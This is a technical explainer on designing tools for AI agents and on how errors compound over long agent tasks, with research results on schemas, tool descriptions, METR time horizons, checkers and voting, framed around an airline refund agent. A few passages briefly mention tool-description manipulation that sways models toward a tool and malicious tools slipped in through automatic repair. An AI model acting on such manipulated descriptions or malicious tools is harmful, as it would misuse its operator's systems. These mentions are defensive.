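The model then fills in the inputs, copying the booking number from an earlier result and choosing a reason code. Next, ordinary software validates the call against the schema. If the call passes, the tool runs, and the model still has to interpret the result. If the tool returns only "455", the model may treat the figure as including bag fees, or as an amount the airline has already paid.

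A model writes a tool call as text, so the software that serves the model has to detect the call in the output before it can be validated. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) ran the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the settings recommended for its model family, and it scored 0% on a test of simple function calls. It scored 96% with software that matched the format the model actually used. The first setup reported no errors, only an absence of tool calls. On 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, the same change raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the number of tasks solved rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. A developer whose agent never seems to use its tools should therefore read the model's raw output before rewriting the tool descriptions.

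### Three kinds of failed call

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, separate three failures that people often lump together:

| Failure | Refund example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The call breaks the input rules | The reason code is "flight cancelled" | Validation, before the tool runs |
| The call is valid but can't run | The booking number has the right format, but no such booking exists | The database, when the tool runs |
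| The call runs but is the wrong thing to do | The reason code is "customer_cancelled", but the airline cancelled | A comparison with the booking or the policy |

In one experiment, an agent attempted eight software troubleshooting tasks using tools described in prose, with a schema, or with a schema and detailed error messages. All three versions contained the same information. With prose, the agent made an average of 5.4 invalid calls per run, 0.5 calls that couldn't run and 0.9 calls that were valid but unhelpful. With a schema, the figures were 3.7, 0 and 3.0. The totals were about 6.9 and 6.8, so the schema changed the kind of mistake more than the number of mistakes. Adding detailed error messages to the schema made no difference.

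The model had only half a billion parameters and solved no tasks under any condition, so the experiment can't show whether schemas help a capable agent succeed. It does show that an agent that makes fewer invalid calls hasn't necessarily improved.

A schema can also restrict what the model writes. In strict mode, the serving software blocks any token that would break the schema, so the model can't produce an invalid call. Wang and Sang tested this on 100 programming problems with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model's only tool ran tests on its code, but on 22 problems it tried to call the function it had been asked to write. Strict mode eliminated these calls, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61. Explaining the tool in more detail barely helped, and a prompt that made the model write out its thoughts first raised the number of wrong calls to 59.

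This is good evidence for enforcing a rule instead of just explaining it. But the test offered only one tool, so strict mode left the model nothing else to call. If an airline's agent has one tool for refunds and another for vouchers, strict mode will stop it from inventing a third, but won't help it choose between the two.

A developer can sometimes prevent a wrong call by removing the argument that the model could get wrong. The booking record already shows who cancelled the flight, so the calculator can read it there instead of requiring the model to supply a reason code.

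### Redesigning the refund tools

Anthropic describes a common error in which developers turn each function of their existing software into a tool without asking whether it suits an agent. The airline could improve its tools in several ways:

| Design choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One purpose per tool | `booking_admin`, with an `action` input for searching, rebooking or refunding | `find_booking`, `change_booking`, `issue_refund` |
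| Combine steps that always go together | A booking lookup, a fee lookup and `calculate_refund` | `quote_refund`, which needs only the booking number |
| Clear names | A voucher tool with the input `amount` | The same tool with the input `amount_usd` |
| Readable identifiers | A 36-character code | `KX4T9P` |
| Short results | All 80 fields of the booking record | Route, date, status, fare and fees |
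| Useful errors | "Error 422" | "`flight_date` must look like 2026-11-14. You sent 14/11. Nothing has changed." |

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, learned the value of giving each tool one purpose. The team wanted the agent to ask users better questions, so it first added a list of questions to the tool that the agent used to submit a plan. This confused the model, because a user's answers might contradict the plan that came with the questions. The team then asked the model to write questions in a special text format, but the model added sentences or left out options. A separate tool for asking questions finally worked. This is one team's experience, not an experiment, but the airline's `booking_admin` could cause the same confusion, since an input that makes sense for a search may not make sense for a refund.

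Matching tools to the parts of a job can also mean combining steps. Anthropic suggests a single tool that finds a free time and schedules a meeting, in place of separate tools for listing people, listing events and creating an event. Similarly, `quote_refund` can look up the booking, find out who cancelled and add up the total, so the model does no arithmetic. Payment should remain a separate step, because the customer should hear the amount before the airline pays it. `quote_refund` could return a quote number, and `issue_refund` could accept only that number, so the model would never type an amount into a payment.

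Names matter for inputs as well as tools. If the voucher system counts in cents, an agent that means $50 but sends an `amount` of 50 will give the customer 50 cents, and schema validation won't catch the error. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a tool for share prices. The tool's description mentioned a start and an end date but didn't list either as an input, so the model asked for several years of prices when the user wanted a few weeks. Where many tools come from different services, a shared prefix such as `booking_` or `payment_` can help the model tell them apart. Anthropic found that prefixes and suffixes gave noticeably different results and that the better choice varied by model, so developers need to test both.

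Models have trouble copying long random identifiers and may make them up. Anthropic reports that replacing them with meaningful names, or even with numbers like 0, 1 and 2, made Claude significantly more precise when retrieving information. Each replacement must still be unique. If a customer has two trips to Denver, "Denver flight" would match both bookings.

Short results save space in the context window. Anthropic gives the example of a tool that fetches a discussion from the messaging service Slack. Its detailed response takes 206 tokens and its concise one takes 72. The concise response leaves out the identifiers of the discussion, the channel and the users. An agent can summarise the discussion without these identifiers, but it needs them to fetch the replies. Anthropic's solution is to let the agent choose the format through an input. The airline could also trim too much from the booking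 record. A field showing that the customer bought her ticket through a travel agency might seem unnecessary, but it could determine whether she gets a refund.

If a result is still too long, the tool can cut it off and add instructions for narrowing the search. Claude Code limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default. Cutting off a result without notice is worse than returning too much, because the agent may conclude that a booking doesn't exist when it was in the part that was cut off.

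Useful error messages have the best experimental support of these choices. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered the tools in 200 function-calling questions and gave the questions to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which answered 59% correctly. Running the model again raised accuracy to 61%. Telling it that its call was invalid and listing the available tools gave 62.5%. When software listed the exact errors in each invalid call and asked for a correction, accuracy reached 79.5%. Sigdel and Baral's agent gained nothing from detailed error messages, probably because its model was too weak to use them.

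### Do better descriptions help?

Most public tools have poor descriptions, at least by researchers' standards. Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers in March 2025 and had a language model compare the descriptions with the code. The model found 3,449 cases in which a description gave the wrong meaning for an input and 3,093 in which the description omitted what the tool returns. About 73% of servers had a tool name that other tools also used. Shared names are a smaller problem than that percentage suggests, because two tools called `read_file` cause trouble only if the same agent has both.

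Hasan and colleagues examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. They counted six kinds of defect, including poor examples and unstated limitations, so almost any short description would have at least one. It is more worrying that 56% didn't clearly state the tool's purpose. Servers maintained by companies were no better than those maintained by volunteers. PayPal's invoice tool, for instance, was described in four words.

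Wang and colleagues tested whether such defects affect selection. They took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, chose the rewritten one 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a separate test, a clear statement of purpose had the largest effect on selection (11.6 percentage points), followed by accuracy (8.8), completeness (5.9) and brevity (1.5). Completeness mattered more when the user's request was detailed.

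These results are little evidence of reliability, because all five servers could do the job and choosing the rewritten one wasn't more correct. The researchers also replaced the tools' names with random codes, which forced the model to rely on descriptions more than it normally would. A description can also make a model choose a tool more often without being any better. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) found that some edits to a description drastically increased how often models used the tool, and it treats this as a security weakness. An airline that connects its agent to other companies' tools should therefore be wary of descriptions that read like advertisements.

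Hasan and colleagues tested whether agents complete more tasks when their tools have better descriptions. They had a language model rewrite the descriptions of 202 tools to include each tool's purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, explanations of the inputs, and examples. They then ran four models on 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points. The largest gain was in finance, where the open model Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 40% to 72.5%.

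The rewritten descriptions had drawbacks. The median number of steps rose by 67%, and results got worse in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and area. The new descriptions may not have caused these declines, though. Three were drops of a single task, and the fourth was a drop of five tasks in web search, where the researchers had also switched to a different search tool.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that, for three of the four models, the researchers used another team's published results as the baseline instead of running the original descriptions themselves. They ran both versions only for Qwen3-Next, whose success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2% while its average number of steps fell from 9.5 to 7.0. This suggests that better descriptions don't have to make an agent slower. However, that model also received shorter descriptions than the others, and a separate breakdown shows most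 of its tasks taking more steps, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average.

The researchers also removed parts of the descriptions to find out which ones mattered, and no combination was best everywhere. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines, against 57.5% with the full description. The difference is only four tasks, but the wording of the description could plausibly explain it. The guidelines included a warning that the price tool leaves out the last day of the requested period, so the agent should ask for one extra day. The limitations section, which appeared only in the full description, included a vague remark about a contradiction that needed resolving. It is worth using tokens to describe precisely how a tool behaves, but probably not to add vague warnings.

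Removing the examples made no significant difference in the study by Hasan and colleagues, but Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that examples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in an internal test with complicated inputs. Both could be true, because examples are most useful where a schema leaves a convention unstated, such as whether a customer number should be "12345" or "USR-12345", and many tools have no such gaps. However, the study had few tasks in each area and could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic's post doesn't describe its test in any detail.

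### The cost of many tools

Every tool definition takes up space in the context window, whether or not the agent uses the tool. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five common services use about 55,000 tokens before the user has written anything. Like documents loaded in advance, the definitions take up this space at every step.

Giving a model more tools also gives it more ways to choose wrongly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 tasks, each with one suitable tool. Adding one unneeded tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for outdated examples in the description and 0.7 for renaming or reordering the inputs. These tasks were unusually simple because an agent with one tool can't choose the wrong one, so the 4.7-point drop may not apply to an agent that already has twenty.

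Claude Code has about twenty tools. Anthropic reports that the team often asks whether it needs them all and sets a high bar for adding more, because each tool gives the model another option to consider. When users wanted help with Claude Code itself, the team had the main agent pass their questions to a second agent, which searches the documentation in its own context window and returns only the answer.

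An agent that needs hundreds of tools can load them on demand. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps three to five others that it uses often. When it needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions of the rest, and the harness loads only the matching definitions. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the tokens in use at the start from about 77,000 to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

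Loading on demand makes descriptions more important, because the agent can't use a tool that its search doesn't find. Anthropic contrasts `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what it can search by and what it returns. An agent looking for a customer's purchases would probably miss the first. The extra search also takes time, and Anthropic sees less benefit from loading on demand for agents with fewer than ten tools, which would include the refund agent.

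Agents can load instructions in the same way. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, and the agent reads the full text only when the skill's short description seems relevant. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) reports at least one defect in over 99% of 238 public skills, and skill authors rarely fixed defects later. The study checked for 26 kinds of defect, drawn mainly from online advice, so the percentage reflects a demanding standard more than it shows that the skills don't work.

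### Calling tools through code

When an agent calls tools one at a time, every result enters its context window. Suppose a storm grounds 30 flights and a manager asks which passengers are still waiting for a refund. The agent might have to read thousands of booking and payment records to find a dozen names.

Alternatively, the model can write a short program that calls the tools. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. It fetches the passengers on each flight, looks up their refunds and prints the names of those who haven't received one. Only those names enter the context window. Ordinary code also handles loops and sums better than a language model reading figures line by line.

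Anthropic reports that this method cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved less, from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but in a single worked example where the agent also loaded its tool definitions on demand. The 37% average is a better guide to what a developer should expect, though it also comes from the company that sells the feature.

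Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, agrees in *Code execution with MCP* that passing results between tools through the model is a problem. But Willison had already stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and ordinary software libraries did the same jobs more effectively. Those may well be the simpler choice for an agent that can already run commands on a computer. An airline's customer service agent shouldn't have such broad access, so it would still need a fixed set of tools.

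The description of a tool's output matters more when the model calls tools through code. The model writes its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know what each tool returns, including the field names. Wang and colleagues found this information missing in 3,093 cases.

The method can also hide details that the model needs. If a program filters the records, the model never reads the occasional note saying that a passenger has died and the refund should go to her family. Anthropic advises against calling tools from code where the model should reason about the intermediate results, and suggests it for operations that are safe to repeat. Refund payments are a poor fit by both criteria. A bug in a loop could send the wrong amount to every passenger on 30 flights before the model receives any output. The airline could let programs use the search tools but require a separate call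 for each payment.

### Tools that agents ignore

An agent may also fail to use a good tool at all. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, gave Claude Code a tool that lists the files connected to a given file in a program. This is useful because a change in one file often requires changes in others. The prompt instructed the agent to call the tool before editing anything, but the agent did not call it in 51 of 88 trials (58%).

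How often the agent used the tool depended heavily on the type of task. It used the tool in 6 of 27 trials where a keyword search would find all the relevant files, and in none of 30 where it had to follow a chain of connections from a file named in the task. It used the tool in all 31 trials where the connections were hidden and the relevant files shared no obvious words with the task. In those 31 trials, it opened 99.4% of the files it needed, compared with 76.2% without the tool. Paipuru had rewritten the prompt for the tasks with hidden connections, moving the instruction into a checklist at the end. But before that change, the agent had already used the tool in 30 of 35 such trials, so the wording explains only a small part of the difference between task types.

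Paipuru suggests that the agent skipped the tool when its usual methods seemed good enough. Those methods fell short on the tasks with chains of connections, where the agent opened only 76.4% of the necessary files and presumably had no way to tell that it had missed the rest. The study used one model and one small program of about 40 files, and it measured which files the agent opened, not whether the resulting code worked.

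A low tool-use score can reflect failed tasks rather than an agent's reluctance to use tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gave computer-use agents 158 tools as an alternative to clicking and typing. Success rose from 8.3% to 20.4% for OpenAI's o3 with a limit of 15 steps, and from 40.1% to 43.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet with a limit of 50. The highest "tool invocation rate" was 36.3%, which the researchers call low. However, their formula gives credit only for completed tasks, so an agent that completes 43% of its tasks can't score above 43%, even if it always makes the right choice about tools.

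If an agent must always take a certain step, enforcing it in code is more reliable than strengthening the instruction, which the model can still ignore. Paipuru recommends forcing the first tool call, which some providers allow. The airline could go further and have the harness look up the refund policy before the model responds to any refund request. Or `issue_refund` could reject any quote that didn't come from the current policy.

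### When a tool changes

Tools change after an agent starts using them. A payment company may rename an input, update its documentation or add a second refund tool. In ordinary software, a renamed input usually causes an error that an engineer fixes. An agent reads the new definition and adapts, which is often an advantage, but it may adapt wrongly without anyone noticing.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated such changes by adding outdated examples to descriptions, renaming inputs and adding unneeded tools. They then tested a repair method that requires no retraining. Software checks each call against the current schema. If the call is invalid, the model receives its original call, the tool's definition and a list of the errors, and gets one attempt to correct it. If the call names no tool, the model must first choose one from the list. In the main tests with Qwen3.5-9B, the method raised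 accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. It fixed 52 of the 67 failures that the changes had caused and didn't break any call that had been correct.

The repairs used 33% to 47% more tokens, and in one run they added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request. How much they helped depended on the model. Llama-4-Scout improved only from 63.5% to 66.5%, mainly because it often failed to name a tool even when asked again.

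Validation can repair only calls that break the rules. Those made up 65 of the 67 failures here, but the researchers designed the changes themselves and made sure that none altered what a tool does. A change in meaning would be more dangerous. If the voucher system switched from dollars to cents but kept the input name `amount`, every call would still pass validation and every voucher would be worth a hundredth of its intended value. The airline can protect itself by renaming the input whenever its meaning changes, so that old calls fail visibly, and by rerunning its test tasks after any change to a tool, even if only the description changes.

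Tools from other companies need extra care because their owners can change them without notice. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that automatic repair could hide an attack that adds a malicious tool, since the repair software would help the agent call it correctly. They recommend checking where new tools come from. A stricter option is to approve a specific version of each tool's definition and block the tool if the definition changes.

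### Do stronger models need well-designed tools?

Some of these problems shrink as models improve. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the same changes on GPT-4o-mini, which they describe as the stronger model, accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0%, and repair made no significant difference. Strict mode helped Llama-3.1-8B with a confusion that would probably never arise in a leading model.

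Some design choices become harmful as models change. The first version of Claude Code gave the model a to-do list and reminded it of its goal every five turns, because it tended to lose track of its task. Anthropic found that later models stuck to the list even when they should have changed course, and the team replaced it with a more flexible tool. Similarly, Claude Code originally searched a vector index and passed the results to the model, but the team later gave the model a search tool so it could find what it needed itself.

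Loading tools on demand removed 49% of the errors for Opus 4 and 42% for the stronger Opus 4.5. The gain in percentage points was smaller for Opus 4.5 (8.6, compared with 25 for Opus 4), largely because it made fewer errors to begin with. Having too many tools in its context window still caused a large share of those errors.

Some tool design compensates for a weak model, and some supplies information that even a capable model lacks. No model can work out from the name `amount` whether a voucher system counts in dollars or cents. A strong model might test the tool with a small amount or ask someone, but a clear name is simpler. A model also needs to be told if a price tool leaves out the last day or a calculator ignores bag fees. Anthropic advises describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, and even a very able colleague would need these facts.

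Safeguards inside the tool also remain useful as models improve. A payment tool that accepts only a valid quote number protects the airline from a model's mistakes, whether they are frequent or rare, and would also protect it from a fault in the harness.

Most of the experiments used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, and none covered the leading models of late 2026, so they can't show how much careful design still matters for the best models. A developer can test this each time a new model comes out by running the same tasks with full and shortened descriptions, then removing whatever no longer helps. Agents can do some of this rewriting themselves, using records of their own runs.

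## How errors build up over a long task and how checks contain them

Good data and good tools make each step more likely to go right, but a long task has many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never repairs one. The probability that it gets through n steps is

success = pⁿ

If steps succeed independently, an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. An agent with per-step success rate p has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. These two agents would score less than one percentage point apart on a benchmark of single steps, although one can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*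 (2025) that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures their length by how long a human expert takes. It pays skilled contractors to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

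Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, then

success(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where t is the human time for the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate q is

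T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% success on tasks of only 23 minutes. These last two figures are calculated from Ord's model, not measured.

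METR's figures allow only a partial check of Ord's model. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It publishes 80% horizons for some models, and these tend to be shorter than Ord's model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where Ord's model predicts 19. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, where Ord's model predicts 44 minutes for the 80% horizon. If the 27-hour agent had the same ratio between the two horizons as GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be about five hours. As of October 2026, METR had no 80% figure for the newest models, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

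### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts another researcher's analysis that fits METR's data with one more parameter, k:

success(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1 this is the original model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 6% of the time. With k = 0.6 the figure is 20%, and with the human value it is 31%. The price is a worse record on short tasks, as the 27-hour agent shows:

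| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, with GPT-5's ratio | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |

The last two curves nearly agree at 80% but differ by a factor of four at 99%. In the comparison that Ord cites, the gap was a factor of 20. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, and that much useful work needs that level of reliability. An airline can't work out how often an agent will get a five-minute refund wrong from a published 50% horizon, so it has to test the agent on refunds.

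It's also doubtful that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and half are hard, with 97%. The agent then succeeds on 48% of tasks with 100 steps. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, that figure would drop to 23% at 200 steps. Instead it drops to 41%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from easy tasks. The agent appears to become more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

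Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's published curves of success rate against task length can't rule out a failure rate that stays constant, or even rises, during each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because their outcomes tend to agree if tasks differ widely in difficulty. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate and some evidence of a rising one among the most capable models. But that interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

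Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic, where each step multiplies the last value by one number and adds another. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48. A second open model also did worse on the shared steps when the task was longer. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half in the second model, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

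Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves.

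METR also cautions that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general capability index into hours. But a manager who reads "27 hours" as three days of delegated work will probably be disappointed.

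### Recovery, repeated mistakes and hard steps

The formula pⁿ leaves out recovery. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes in time, 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Ord suggests that better recovery might explain why humans' success rates fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer, though a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

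Mistakes also aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the knowledge and the plan that a long task required, so that only execution could go wrong. The models were more likely to make a mistake when the context already contained their earlier ones. Larger models showed the effect too, but reasoning before answering reduced it. If an agent picks the wrong booking, every later step uses the wrong data, and the mistakes in its context make further ones more likely.

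Hard steps also tend to cluster. Suppose a task has 95 routine steps, each with a 99.99% success rate, and five that require judgement, each with a 90% success rate. The agent completes the task 58% of the time. Making the routine steps perfect would raise this only to 59%, while raising the five hard ones to 99% would bring it to 94%. In a refund, the hard steps are choosing between two similar bookings and deciding which policy applies, so the airline should add checks to those steps before adding one to every tool call.

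### What an imperfect checker achieves

The best check is usually ordinary code that compares a result with something the agent didn't write. After the search, the harness can confirm that the booking matches the customer's route and date. Before the payment, it can reject a refund larger than the ticket price. A coding agent can run the program's tests after every change, though they catch only the faults they cover. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit those tests.

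If no such rule exists, a second model can review the work. It should receive the booking and the policy themselves, because the first agent's summary may repeat the mistake the reviewer is supposed to find.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 70% of an agent's attempts are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
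|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 accepted results, 63 are right, or 91%. In general,

share of accepted results that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of attempts that are right, a is the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and b is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If the checker let through only 5% of wrong attempts, the figure would be 98%. The same checker does much worse on difficult work. When only 10% of attempts are right, the original version accepts 9 right results and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of what it passes is wrong. A developer who measures a checker on typical requests will overestimate it on the unusual ones, where the airline needs it most.

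### Retries and shared blind spots

When the checker rejects an attempt, the agent can try again. If every attempt has the same independent 70% chance of being right, retrying until the checker accepts takes 1.45 attempts on average, and the accepted results are still right 91% of the time. Retries let the agent complete more tasks, but the quality of the results depends on the checker.

This changes if attempts share blind spots. Suppose the agent always gets 70% of the tasks right and always gets the other 30% wrong, perhaps because it misreads one clause of the refund policy. One attempt per task gives the same figures as before, but retries now make the accepted results worse:

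| | Independent attempts | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks accepted after one attempt | 69% | 69% |
| Accepted results that are right | 91% | 91% |
| Tasks accepted after up to five attempts | 99.7% | 90% |
| Accepted results that are right | 91% | 78% |

On the tasks that it can't do, the agent keeps submitting wrong answers until the checker happens to pass one. This assumes that the checker judges each attempt independently, since one that always rejects the same wrong answer wouldn't have this problem. Real agents fall between the two columns, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. A retry is more useful if something has changed, such as a corrected input, a different search method or another model. A developer should also limit the number of attempts and treat a task that needed four attempts as suspect, even if the checker passed the last one.

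### Voting over a million steps

Voting combines several attempts without a separate checker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used voting to have language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. If each move had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

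The system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent with only the context needed for that move. The agent returned its move and the resulting position. As *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting rule, the system sampled answers to each step until one was ahead of the others by K votes. If the votes are independent and there are only two candidates, the right one wins with probability

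1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^K)

where p is the chance that a single vote is right. At p = 99%, a lead of three votes would leave about one wrong move in a million, and so a 34% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of four would raise that to 99%, at the cost of about four model calls per move. The real run finished with no errors.

The result shows that a very long task can be completed even when the error rate per step is high. But it depended on knowing the method for solving the puzzle in advance, on each move having one right answer that software could compare between votes, and on starting each agent with a clean context so that earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it. METR reserves the term "long task" for work that doesn't split so easily, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem.

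Voting, like averaging, reduces only random error, so it doesn't correct a mistake that the voters share. The airline could use a vote to decide whether a cancellation counts as its fault, because there are only two possible answers, but not to choose a message to a customer, because no two drafts would match.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to after a failure. Suppose a reliable check runs after every 10 steps of the earlier 100-step task, in which each step succeeds 99% of the time. The agent completes a 10-step block 90% of the time. If it may repeat a failed block once, its success rate over the whole task rises from 37% to 91%, and with two repeats it reaches 99%. Each repeat takes 10 steps instead of 100. An agent that repeated failed blocks until they passed would need about 111 steps on average to finish, compared with about 273 if it discovered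 its errors only at the end and started again.

Zhao's arithmetic experiment supports the idea. When Qwen3-8B received the correct value after step 24 and did the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. The improvement may have come partly from the shorter lists of numbers and partly from removing the model's earlier reasoning. In practice, somebody has to know that the saved value is right, because every restart from a checkpoint taken just after the agent chose the wrong booking will repeat the mistake.

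A good checkpoint for a coding agent would include the files, the database and a short note of what the agent has established. When the agent returns to a checkpoint, the harness should restore the context as well. Since a model's own errors make new ones more likely, keeping one line such as "searching by surname returned two bookings" is probably more useful than keeping the full text of the failed attempt.

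### When to intervene

Agents repair many errors without help, so stepping in immediately can waste effort or interrupt a recovery. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 traces of agents using desktop programs and websites. The desktop agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the web agent on GPT-5. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors found, or 52%.

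| | Errors | Repaired | Median steps to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks | 1,202 | 54.8% | 2 |
| Web tasks | 201 | 32.8% | 3 |

Some of the gap between the two rows may come from the records, because the web traces had no screenshots, which made repairs harder to confirm. Repair rates also differed between models. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%.

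Agents typically noticed an error after about one step. In 73% of the desktop cases where they visibly noticed and then repaired an error, the repair took at most two more steps. The slowest repair took 78 steps. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the first repair helps with later ones, but agents may simply repair the same easy kinds of error every time.

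Repairing only some of the errors in a run seems to help little. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. This fits the idea that one unrepaired error can be enough to make a task fail. However, runs with partial repairs must contain at least two errors, so they may involve harder tasks.

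Duan and colleagues propose letting the agent continue when it will probably recover and helping when it probably won't. Their prediction method, ReCoF, uses the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to repair, and roughly 70% of its warnings were correct. This was better than the methods it was compared with. However, the researchers started from errors they had already labelled, while a live system must detect them first. They also tested no interventions, so the study can't show that acting on the predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

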